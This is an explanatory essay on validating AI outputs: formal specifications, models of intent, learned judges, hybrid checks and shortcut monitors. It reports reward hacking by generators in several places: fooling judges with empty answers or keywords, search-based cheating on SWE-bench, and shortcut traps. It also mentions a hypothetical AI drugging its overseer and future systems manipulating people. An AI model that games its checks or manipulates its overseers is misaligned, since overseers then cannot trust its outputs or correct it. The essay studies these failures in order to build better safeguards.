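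This calculation assumes that deliveries fail independently. If snow closes the only road for three weeks once in a century, the real risk is at least 1% a year, about seven times the proven limit, even though the proof is still valid. The verified drone software that Cook described had a similar problem.

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an earlier proposal of this type, still requires people to say what they want, but they do so before the AI system makes its plans. Developers train a world model on scientific data and separately elicit "desirabilities" from human stakeholders, and the system then plans using both. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that developers can train a purely descriptive world model that is accurate enough about the critical dynamics and that a group of people fully understands. This is hard because accurate models of complicated systems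 are often too complicated for anyone to follow.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple is a programme director, funds work in this direction through its Safeguarded AI programme. A notebook from the programme, hosted by the research lab Ink & Switch, starts from the idea that formal guarantees of AI safety begin as a modelling problem. It develops a modelling language based on Petri nets, which represent a system as tokens that move between places, and extends it one feature at a time. Its three examples are an industrial gas supply chain, a truck fleet and a semiconductor factory. Another post presents alifib, an experimental programming language and proof assistant in which diagrams are the programs.

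These examples suit a first attempt because engineers designed all three kinds of system and can measure most of what happens in them. A model of everything that a general-purpose AI agent might affect would be a far larger project, and modelling languages are only a preliminary step towards it.

### Objections to proofs about the real world

Zac Hatfield-Dodds and other critics of guaranteed safe AI object that specifications of real-world harm are hard to write and that world models are hard to validate. An empty oxygen tank is an easy harm to define, but it would be much harder to write a formula for misleading a patient about the risks of an operation. As for world models, physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules, and even with such rules nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions.

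Another objection is that nobody has a formal specification of their wishes in their head. People have to judge informally whether a formal text would lead to good results, and they do this badly even when the text is only a few hundred lines long. On this view, the AI system might as well refer directly to people's informal judgement. Defenders of formal specifications answer that informal judgement varies between people, within one person, and between situations that should count as equivalent. That's true, and a fixed text at least gives many people time to examine it before anyone relies on it. But the specifications in SWE-Proof are already long, and they cover only repairs to ordinary software. A specification of real-world harm would presumably be much longer, so the objection is a serious one.

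Supporters also say that critics have misread them. They claim that if a system guarantees a property, a formal proof of this exists and is worth writing down where practical, not that formal methods can find the right rules for any safety property someone might want. (Strictly, some true statements about programs have no proof in a given logic, but engineers rarely build anything whose safety depends on one.) They add that engineers have always coped with a complicated world by simplifying it. Chip designers, for example, follow design rules that give strong assurance about how a chip will behave, without modelling every atom. This is a good answer for things that people design from scratch, but it helps less with hospitals, markets and elections, which nobody can redesign to make them easier to verify.

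*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* takes a more modest position that seems easier to defend. It recommends formal verification as one layer of defence among several, and says that earlier position papers caused problems by taking the opposite stance. A proof removes the gap between specification and implementation, so an attacker can no longer exploit a mistake there. But the gap between the specification and the world remains, and so do side channels, such as computation time that reveals a secret.

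### Ruling out particular harms

The user of the outcome pump needed a good rescue, which requires much more than avoiding a disaster. A validator that only has to block certain harms can work with a much shorter description. *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* proposes a "specification of non-catastrophe", which must be good enough to ensure that most people remain physically and mentally intact. The AI system would also have a shutdown timer, so people could change course at regular intervals. If people survive each period with their judgement unimpaired, they can correct whatever else the specification left out.

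The validator accepts an output only with a proof that the output could not cause any of the listed harms. It never has to describe which outputs would meet the intent, so it will accept many useless ones. It will also reject many harmless outputs because nobody could prove them harmless.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI list devices that could block a harm at a point engineers control: a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that run only in one region or for a limited time. But the guarantee covers only the harm as defined, and a list of known pathogens would not include a new one.

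A specification can exclude a harm that it doesn't mention. Adam Chlipala, an MIT computer science professor who works on formal verification, gives the example of an internet service that adds positive numbers. Suppose its specification requires only that every output be positive, and someone has proved that the service meets it. An attacker who could make the service run any program could make it return zero. The proof rules that out, so no such attack exists. The same reasoning works for any specification that forbids at least one thing the attacker's program could do, so whoever writes the specification doesn't need to foresee any method of attack.

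This one line provides an impressive amount of protection, but it doesn't establish that the service adds correctly. An attacker who could change the results only to other positive numbers would not violate the specification.

The narrower claim therefore seems right for harms that a physical or digital barrier can block. It is weaker for harms that depend on people's own judgement, including breaches of the requirement that they stay "mentally intact". To apply that requirement, a validator has to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. That distinction depends partly on how people would want to be influenced, which is again a question about intent.

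### Specifications that never mention people

Chlipala goes further in a 2026 series of posts on his blog, *Structure and Guarantees*. He argues that an AI system could use detailed models of people internally while its *top-level specification*, the statement that someone ultimately has to read and trust, doesn't mention people.

Part of his reason is that complicated specifications are the biggest risk in formal verification. He compares humans to a complex legacy system, because evolution never favoured people whose values were easy to express in code. If a specification covers 100 concerns and each can interact with every other, the proof may have to cover about 10,000 cases. He also worries about how an AI system would behave while it was still learning what people want. It might use their social-media feeds to provoke strong emotions, because this is an efficient way to discover their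 preferences. Forbidding such tactics would require specifying some morality in advance, which could be as hard as specifying the values themselves.

The constructive part of the argument comes from a technique that already works for software and hardware. A program depends on a compiler, which translates it for the machine, and the compiler depends on a processor. In *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, Chlipala describes how verifying these separately can miss failures. Suppose a program tries to read the 101st item of a list of 100. The programmer may have assumed that this returns a safe default value, while the compiler's developers assumed that no program would do it and so let the compiler do anything in that case. The combined system can then fail even though the proofs for the program and the compiler are both correct.

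*End-to-end verification* proves a single theorem about all the layers together, so a mismatch between layers makes the proof fail. Chlipala's group has done this for all the digital parts of an internet-connected lightbulb. Someone relying on the result has to trust only the top specification, which describes what the whole system should do, and the bottom one, which describes what it runs on, because a mistake in between either prevents the proof or doesn't affect the theorem.

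Chlipala hopes to treat models of people like the specification of the compiler:

1. In an end-to-end proof, nobody has to trust the specifications of the internal parts.
2. An AI system's model of people could be an internal part that helps it meet some wider goal.
3. If the wider goal doesn't mention people, the specification that someone has to trust doesn't mention them either.

Suppose the office sorts the customer list only so that another program can send out invoices. A wider specification could require that every customer receive exactly one invoice. It would then not matter whether Öberg comes under O or after Z, so checking the output would no longer require guessing which one the office wanted.

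Suppose a clerk looks customers up by eye, and the wider specification requires that she can find any customer within ten seconds. This requirement doesn't mention the alphabet, but the proof depends on how she searches, which nobody can derive from the design of the processor. The proof's assumptions about the world therefore have to include a description of the clerk. So where people are part of the system's surroundings, Chlipala's method can replace a model of what they want with a model of what they do. This is an advantage because a developer can test a model of behaviour by watching the clerk. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, that behaviour alone cannot reveal what people want, is no obstacle if the proof needs only the behaviour.

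But somebody still chose ten seconds and decided that the clerk should be able to find customers. Chlipala accepts that getting the top-level specification right remains a problem. *An Anthropic Principle for Formulations of AI Alignment* proposes basing the specification for a very powerful AI system on the "well-integrated computational power" characteristic of any agent capable of confronting the alignment problem, rather than on human values. This is attractive because mathematicians and engineers can write exact definitions of computational concepts.

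People's safety under such a specification depends on whether anything else could satisfy it. A planet covered in well-connected computers, with nobody left alive, seems to have a great deal of integrated computational power. If excluding this requires an extra clause that refers to people, the specification loses its intended advantage. Chlipala planned to follow the proposal with a post about the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI system that turns everything into paperclips. This is a good test case because such a system might also need a lot of well-integrated computing. A specification at this level also doesn't determine how to handle everyday requests, such as where to put Öberg.

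*Abstraction Boundaries and Bubbles of Legibility*, another post in the series, suggests redesigning parts of the world so that automated systems can reason about them reliably, and concentrating the alignment problems at well-defined interfaces with everything else. For example, a warehouse could run entirely on machines and accept only structured orders. Formal checks could cover the inside of the warehouse, and guessing what a customer meant would be confined to the order form.

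### Language models as an account of human values

In October 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that language models had changed the dispute. He was responding to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), co-founded by Yudkowsky, which had long seen a serious difficulty in the fact that nobody could write down a function separating good outcomes from bad ones. Language models now come close to being such a function. They can judge a described outcome much as a person would, and any current model would reject an explosion as a way to rescue someone's mother. Barnett concluded that if developers can direct an AI system at that function, specifying what people want is easier than MIRI had suggested.

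Barnett doesn't dispute the story of the outcome pump. In a later exchange under the essay, he said he disagreed with the wider case for pessimism that people had built on it. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can connect a function directly to an AI system. The function needs some physical form, such as a person who presses a button, and a system that experimented to learn what controls the button would discover that drugging the person works too. Barnett thinks supervisors can stay in control, because evaluating is usually easier than generating and because tools with no goals of their own can help with monitoring. The two never agreed on what they were arguing about. Yudkowsky kept returning to the narrow point of his essay, and Barnett complained that Yudkowsky had repeatedly missed the point of the objection.

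One argument holds that human values are so complicated that an AI system is unlikely to acquire them unless developers know how to steer it. A commenter pointed out that this would be nearly as true of simple values. If a description takes N bits, the chance of hitting it by luck is 2⁻ᴺ, which is already below one in a billion for N = 30. Complexity therefore matters less than it first appears, and language models already show that networks can learn very complicated functions. On this view, the hard part is getting a learned function that captures human values to serve as the system's own values.

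Some doubt that this distinction between knowing values and acting on them applies to language models. One commenter observed that turning text into action is easy, and that language models mostly act properly when they receive a simple request. *Foom & Doom 2* offers an explanation that would make both sides partly right. It attributes the good behaviour of today's models to imitation of human text. It predicts that future AI systems will instead get their behaviour from reinforcement learning, and argues that this will lead them to manipulate and exploit people. In the train puzzles, only the models trained on verifiable rewards cheated, which supports this prediction a little, though cheating at a puzzle is very different from exploiting people.

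Barnett's side has gained support among researchers. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who co-wrote *Catastrophic Goodhart*, says that training on human text produces something that understands human values "fairly innately". He had left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. Dalrymple has also lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

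A judge's model of what people want may be good enough for grading ordinary outputs but fail on outputs that training has selected for high scores, as happened with the judge that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned. A single accuracy figure can hide this difference. Barnett's observation therefore supports using such a judge to check a limited number of outputs that nobody optimised against it, but is much weaker evidence that the judge would be safe as a training reward.

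### Agents that do not aim for the grade

In essays from 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues against building any agent that searches for the plan its grader scores highest, an approach that many of these proposals assume. Every realistic grader overrates some plans, and with a wide enough search, the top-scoring plan is likely to be one of those. A better model of intent doesn't solve this, because the agent's search still favors plans that the model overrates.

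Turner compares two children. One values working hard, while the other wants his mother to judge that he works hard. Only the second has a reason to look for ways to fool her, though she may be equally easy to fool in both cases. Turner concludes that developers should try to produce agents like the first child, using feedback to shape an agent's values instead of making it something for the agent to pursue. The feedback then has to be right about the behaviour that occurs in training, which is much easier than being right about every conceivable plan.

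In the planted-error experiments by Egashira and colleagues, models came to exploit a keyword without any plan to fool the checker, so an agent can pick up bad habits from a faulty validator even if it never aims for a high score. Turner's advice therefore doesn't remove the need for good validators in training. But training reinforced only what the models already happened to do, which is very different from searching all possible outputs, and Turner's argument relies on that difference.

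His proposal is hard to put into practice because the two children behave identically whenever their mother can tell whether the work is good. A validator that checks only their work therefore cannot distinguish them, so a developer would need some evidence about the agent's reasons as well as its outputs.

### What the disagreements are about

Some of these disputes matter less when the task is narrow. Yudkowsky's argument gives little reason to distrust a formal specification for a sorting program with no network access, apart from the choice of ordering. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI have so far chosen examples such as supply chains and door locks on computers, where the harms have fairly clear definitions. The two sides conflict only over AI systems that act freely in the world. For those systems, it is up to those who want to avoid a model of intent to define harm in a way that covers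 manipulation as well as explosions.

Barnett, Turner and the Qwen Team are mainly concerned with how strongly a generator optimises against its validator. Experiments can settle part of this for particular generators and validators, but they can't yet show what will happen with much stronger optimisation. Researchers disagree about how many mistakes people will be able to survive in that case. Garriga-Alonso expects developers to fail many times and learn from each failure. Leike, in the same Transformer article, says safeguards can develop step by step along with the models, but Yudkowsky fears there won't be enough time for that.

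Other disagreements disappear once people say what their model is a model of. The world model in guaranteed safe AI may describe trucks, roads and tanks in great detail without estimating what a user wants, so a check that uses it still has no model of intent. Chlipala does not object to an AI system that models people, as long as nobody has to trust the model. Supporters of formal checks also mostly accept that someone has to work out what people want before writing the specification. Of these proposals, only Chlipala's "well-integrated computational power" tries to skip that step, and anyone defending it would have to show that a world without people cannot satisfy it.

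## Using a model of intent to write and supplement specifications

When someone has to work out what people want before a formal check can run, a language model can make the first guess for that person to correct. Developers can also use a model of intent alongside the check, by having a learned judge assess the same output that a program tests. Both approaches are meant to keep the flexibility of a learned validator while limiting the harm from its errors. How well they work depends largely on where those errors end up and whether anyone can see them before the output is used.

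### From a request to confirmed examples

*Intent Formalization*, an article by Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research, uses that term for translating an informal request into specifications that a program can check. Suppose someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. A language model will typically write the program that keeps one copy, without mentioning that there was a choice.

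TiCoder, a system that Lahiri and colleagues built, puts the choice to the user:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs from the request, along with tests that each pair an input with an expected output.
2. The system runs the candidates and looks for inputs on which they disagree.
3. It shows the user a test with such an input, and the user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined".
4. It discards candidates that conflict with the answers and ranks the rest. Developers keep the approved tests and can run them again whenever the program changes.

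The candidates serve as a rough model of intent because their differences reflect the ways the language model might interpret the request. A question that splits them evenly removes half of them whatever the answer. Ten such questions could in principle distinguish among about a thousand equally likely interpretations.

In a controlled study, 15 professional developers correctly judged whether AI-written code was right 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it. They also found the work less mentally tiring with TiCoder. This is a large improvement for very little effort, but the study was small and used short benchmark problems. For a large program, generating enough different candidates takes a lot of computation.

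TiCoder can only generate questions about inputs for which the candidate programs give different outputs, so it can't reveal a misreading that all of them share. If every candidate for the customer-sorting task compares character codes, they all put "de Vries" after "Zimmer", and the user never gets a question about it. The user will then find the error only by trying a name that starts with a lowercase letter.

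Unlike a test, which covers one input, a postcondition applies to all of them. In 2024 Endres and colleagues had language models write postconditions from plain-language descriptions and tried them on Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs in large Java projects. The postconditions caught one bug in eight, including some that the older tool Daikon missed. Daikon infers rules from a program's runs, so it can record a bug's effects as normal behaviour, whereas a language model can start from what the code is supposed to do.

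Correct code fails a postcondition that is too strict, and a developer can then read the failed condition and see that it is wrong. A postcondition that is too weak causes no failure that would prompt anyone to look, so someone has to test the specification itself.

### Scoring a drafted specification

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, proposes a way to do this before anyone has written the program. It needs a few inputs with outputs known to be right. A specification is *correct* on these tests if it accepts every right output. To measure whether it is also *complete*, a program alters the right outputs and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects:

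completeness = altered outputs rejected / all altered outputs

One task is to find the elements that two lists share. GPT-4 wrote a specification requiring that every item in the result occur in both lists and that no item occur twice. For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the specification accepts the right result, [4, 5], and rejects [6], because 6 is only in one list. But it also accepts [4] or [5], because it doesn't require the result to contain everything the lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", while the automatic measure gave it 0.6. Requiring that an item be in the result if and only if it is in both lists would fix the specification.

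Lahiri's tool could check 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. With a few exceptions, those that reviewers had called strong scored above 0.66 and those they had called weak scored below it. The exceptions were often the reviewers' mistakes. The tool found at least two more specifications that the reviewers had overrated. It also found three tasks in which someone had copied a test incorrectly, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25.

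The known outputs are the measure's only record of intent, so a wrong one makes a good specification look incorrect. The completeness score also depends on which alterations the program makes. If it only swapped two customers in a sorted list, a specification that required order alone would score 1, even though it also allows missing customers.

The altered outputs that pass the check are useful because someone who cannot see the gap in GPT-4's formula can still tell immediately whether 4 alone is an acceptable answer.

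### Whether people understand what they confirm

A user who approves a formal specification has to understand what it permits. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether 55 adults, most of them from the general public, could do this. The specifications used signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about time, such as "stay out of this area until step 12".

Participants saw a map and a specification for a simulated robot. The robot won if it reached a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of an opponent. Participants had to decide whether the robot would win on every route the specification allowed, that is, whether the specification captured the intent. Each person answered ten questions and earned two dollars for each correct answer.

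Participants got 65% right on average, where guessing would give 50%. Some had to draw example routes before they answered, and some of those also learned whether their routes obeyed the specification. People who only read the specification scored 62%, those who drew routes without feedback scored 66%, and those who got feedback scored 67%. The differences in score were not statistically significant, although drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent.

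The routes people drew may explain why the exercise didn't help. People who wrongly approved a bad specification were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it than people who correctly rejected one. But they hadn't found a route that obeyed the specification and still lost. One participant imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and looked for ways it could get caught, which is the right approach because one such route is enough to show that the specification is bad.

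A reviewer who is right 65% of the time is a weak safeguard. Suppose one in ten drafted specifications is wrong, and the reviewer is equally accurate on good and bad ones. Out of a thousand, the reviewer approves 585 good specifications and 35 bad ones, so the error rate falls only from 10% to about 5.6%. The reviewer also rejects 315 good specifications.

Training in logic may not solve the problem. Hurley and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which accuracy was below 50%, even when people saw the specification translated into ordinary language or drawn as a decision tree. Experts in formal methods did only slightly better than novices and were much more confident. Both experiments used abstract games. People might do better with specifications about their own work, but real intentions are also less clear than "reach the target and avoid the opponents".

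This is a serious difficulty for any method that relies on a person approving a formula. A misreading of intent is visible in the text before anyone uses the program, but most readers can't reliably recognise it. TiCoder avoids part of the difficulty by asking about single examples that a program has chosen. Hurley and colleagues similarly suggest that software should search for the borderline cases and show them to the reviewer.

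Another approach is to make the formal language easier to read. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes Astrogator, a system for Ansible, a language that administrators use to configure computers. Astrogator translates the request into a formal query that resembles ordinary English. The user confirms the query, and a program checks the generated code against it.

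Showing users the code itself would be a poor way to help them catch mistakes. In one task, the generated code had to set an environment variable. It searched the settings file for lines beginning with the variable's name but left out the equals sign after the name, so a search for "key" would also match "keys" and could overwrite a different setting. Few users would notice this in the code, but they could easily check a query that says which variable to set.

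On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. These figures measure how well Astrogator applies a query, not how well people understand one. Councilman and colleagues also expect the query to leave things out. Someone who asks for a file at a certain location may care who owns it, what it contains and who can read it. Even a perfect translation of the request omits preferences the user didn't state, so it permits programs the user would reject.

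### Running both kinds of check

Instead of relying on the specification alone, a developer can run a fixed check and a learned judge on the same output. Suppose a strict program accepts 86% of correct outputs and 1% of wrong ones, while a lenient judge accepts 92% and 15%. (These figures are invented.) If their errors are independent, the chance that both accept an output is the product of the two rates:

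correct outputs: 0.86 × 0.92 = 0.79

wrong outputs: 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.0015

The chance that at least one accepts is 1 minus the chance that both reject:

correct outputs: 1 − 0.14 × 0.08 = 0.99

wrong outputs: 1 − 0.99 × 0.85 = 0.16

The last column below shows what this means for a generator that is right one time in ten.

| Rule for acceptance | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are correct |
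|---|---|---|---|
| Strict program alone | 86% | 1% | 91% |
| Lenient judge alone | 92% | 15% | 41% |
| Both must accept | 79% | 0.15% | 98% |
| Either may accept | 99% | 16% | 41% |

Whether the judge is worth adding as a second requirement depends on how often the generator is right. In a thousand outputs from this generator, requiring both the strict program and the judge to accept an output rejects about 7 more correct outputs and about 8 more wrong ones than using the strict program alone. That is worthwhile if accepting a wrong output is at least as bad as rejecting a correct one. If the generator were right half the time, requiring both would reject 34 more correct outputs and 4 more wrong ones, so accepting a wrong output would have to be about eight times as bad as rejecting a correct one for the judge to be worth adding.

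The independence assumption matters. If the judge accepts every wrong output that gets past the strict program, requiring both to accept still lets through 1% of wrong outputs, and the judge only adds rejections of correct ones. This can easily happen when both checkers miss the same subtle mistakes.

Training the generator against two checkers makes its wrong outputs more likely to pass both. Suppose one wrong output in a thousand has a feature that fools both checkers, and 0.05% of the other wrong outputs also pass, for a total of about 0.15%. Training rewards the generator whenever its output has this feature. If training raises the feature's share to half of all wrong outputs, the combined check accepts just over half of them. Neither checker has changed, but the 0.15% rate applied only to the outputs the generator produced before training.

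Requiring both checkers to accept an output still gives some protection, as a panel of judges does, because an output that wrongly passes only one of them is rejected. Accepting an output when either checker passes it reduces protection, because any error the weaker checker misses gets through. One of the hybrid mathematics checkers failed this way.

People usually don't notice the judge's misreadings under either rule. If the judge wrongly rejects a good output, no one gets to look at it, and if it wrongly accepts a bad one, that output arrives with two approvals instead of one.

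### An intent check beside the rules

*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a combined check of this kind for training language models to follow instructions. One example asks for the title of a blog post inside double angle brackets. A script can check for the brackets, but a model can pass that check by putting the word "title" inside them instead of writing a title.

Their remedy, IntentCheck, has a language model work out what the instruction is for and judge whether the response achieves it. The reward is

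R = V_T × V_H

where V_T is the intent verdict and V_H is the verdict of all the other checks, each 0 or 1. V_H itself combines scripts for things like format and length with a language model's verdicts on written criteria such as style. A response earns reward only if it passes everything.

To measure cheating, Guo and colleagues wrote trap instructions with known shortcuts, such as copying a placeholder or repeating a letter to reach a word count. They kept these out of the reward, so the generator earned no reward for learning to avoid them. IntentCheck lowered the rate of shortcuts on these traps from 14.53% to 7.60%. In a run with scripts alone, the rate peaked at 65.74%. Penalising the generator for moving away from its starting point did not prevent the cheating, but even a judge with 7 billion parameters reduced it considerably.

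The traps detect only shortcuts that somebody thought of, so the true rate of cheating could be higher. In the usual setup, the same language model judged both intent and the written criteria. If it misunderstands an instruction, it may do so in both judgments, which then provide much less protection than two independent verdicts would.

If IntentCheck misreads the intent, the error enters the reward and the generator learns it. Developers can read a sample of verdicts during training, but the user of the finished model sees only its outputs. That user is worse off than one who is asked to confirm a specification and so has a text to examine. But IntentCheck can assess qualities that nobody knows how to formalise, such as whether a title suits the post.

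### Audits that overrule a verifier

A combined check can also give one component a veto, as Ma and colleagues do with the audit that overrules their program verifier. Write Ω for the fraction of proof obligations that the program meets, weighted by importance. The score is

s = Ω − 1 (if the specification has changed) − 3 (if the proof assumes its conclusion) + 2 (if the program verifies and passes the audit)

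Suppose the generator deletes the clause that requires a sorted list to keep every customer. The verifier then accepts the program that returns an empty list, so Ω is 1. The audit subtracts 1 and withholds the bonus, which leaves a score of 0. If the generator instead leaves the specification intact and writes a program that meets only 60% of the obligations, it scores 0.6, which is more than it gets by weakening the specification.

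The generator can safely run the audit on its own work before submitting it, because the audit compares texts and makes no judgment that the generator could influence. The audit also doesn't estimate intent, so any misreading of intent stays in the contract. A person can look for it there before training starts, though people have difficulty reading such texts.

### The Qwen Team's judges and monitor

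*The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team supplements an ordinary test suite with models of intent at two points. Before training, the team used the judge it had compared with human annotators to filter out faulty tasks. Some of these had instructions that were only a few words long or referred to private Slack conversations, and some had tests that required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two benchmarks and left a third about the same.

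If this judge misinterprets a task, it may discard good training data or keep bad data that teaches the generator something wrong. Developers can inspect its choices before training begins, so this is a fairly safe use of a fallible model.

During training, a behaviour monitor checks how the generator arrived at its answer against a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original fix on GitHub or opening later versions of the code. Each entry gives the evidence to look for, the information that might leak, and the action to take. When a run matches a serious pattern, the monitor reduces the reward. Periodically, an AI reviewer examines recent runs for new shortcuts, and those that recur go onto the list.

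The Qwen Team compared training with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. The averages were:

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, flagged as a shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests, not flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total, the sum of the other two rows, went down. A developer who looked only at the tests would have concluded that the monitor made the generator worse, even though the generator solved about 50% more tasks without a flagged shortcut.

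The paper's introduction attributes these figures to both the judge and the monitor, but the comparison in the table varies only the monitor. The monitor that penalised the generator in training was also used afterwards to flag shortcuts, so a generator that had learned an unlisted shortcut would appear honest in the table. The large rise in unflagged solutions is good evidence that the monitor changed the generator's behaviour, but the 0.56% figure is weaker evidence that almost all cheating has stopped.

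A person can read the monitor's list, and each penalty comes with a record of the commands that triggered it, so mistaken penalties are fairly easy to find. When the list is missing a pattern, the monitor records nothing, and someone has to notice the shortcut in a run that looked successful.

To evaluate web pages, the Qwen Team has a language model plan a series of clicks, scrolls and form entries, which a real browser carries out. A judge then scores the recording against written criteria. Judges that saw only the code and still images had encouraged generators to write longer and longer code, but length stayed stable with the interactive judge. Training on the pages this judge picked as the best of four raised the score in a human evaluation from 78 to 84.

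The judge can still be wrong about what a user would want, and it will miss a broken button if the plan doesn't include pressing it. But anyone can watch the recording to see what the judge based its decision on, without reading the code.

### Repairing a judge that has been fooled

When a generator produces an output that fools a judge, the developer can *harden* the judge by adding that output to its training data with the correct verdict. Gupta and Joshi report that Li and colleagues fine-tuned their judge on short strings known to fool it, after it had accepted mostly empty answers in half of their original training runs. Over ten runs, the average number of false acceptances fell from 655 to 42, and the hardened judges prevented all eight collapses that false acceptances had caused on two sets of problems.

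Li and colleagues then searched for new strings that the hardened judges would wrongly accept, and found some with false acceptance rates of 8.75% to 31%. Hardening had removed the errors that this generator was exploiting, but similar errors remained that another generator could exploit, or that could turn up in a longer training run. Zhao and colleagues trained a judge to reject answers that had been cut off early, which reduced its error rate on a known set of trick phrases to 0.1%. They tested that judge only on fixed outputs, so we don't know how well it would resist a generator in training.

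A developer whose exact checker is too slow or expensive to use constantly can also run it at intervals. In the experiments with planted errors, switching to an exact checker at every tenth step was enough to restart stalled training. Preventing a collapse required an exact check at every second step, and even then the generator kept producing the keyword that had fooled the faulty checker. Using the exact checker for half of all training is expensive, and many tasks have no exact checker.

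An error in a hardened judge is spread across the network's weights, where a person can't read it. Developers learn about it from an attack or from a training run that goes wrong. They can do much of the searching for such errors before users see any outputs, but finding none doesn't show that none exist.

### Errors in the written criteria

In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the problem was a faulty list of criteria, which a better judge doesn't fix. Suppose a rubric for medical answers awards a point each for naming the likely causes of chest pain, mentioning the warning signs, and advising the reader to call an ambulance if those signs appear. Two answers do all three, but one opens with the ambulance advice and the other puts it after a thousand words about indigestion. A perfectly accurate judge gives both three points, because no criterion requires urgent advice to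 come first.

In tests collected by Gupta and Joshi, the quality of the rubric itself clearly affected results. A model trained using rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on the health benchmark HealthBench, compared with 35.9 when the rubrics were written with one. Scores fell gradually as rubrics became less complete, while reversing the criteria cut a score from 23.4 to 2.9.

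A validator that checks pages against a list can also be reliable for comparing generators but a poor choice for deciding whether to accept a particular page. The Qwen Team had judges score web pages from eight models against lists that averaged 26 items. The resulting ranking of the models correlated with people's ranking at 0.81 to 0.91, but the judges agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons between pages. Errors that cancel out over hundreds of pages still affect each decision.

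One advantage of written criteria is that a specialist can read them in ordinary language before training. A doctor would probably notice a medically wrong criterion. It is harder to notice that the criteria omit the order of the advice, because the doctor imagines sensible answers, which already put the ambulance first. People overlook the empty list in a sorting specification for the same reason. A developer can make such an omission easier to see by briefly training a generator against the draft criteria and showing the doctor the highest-scoring answers.
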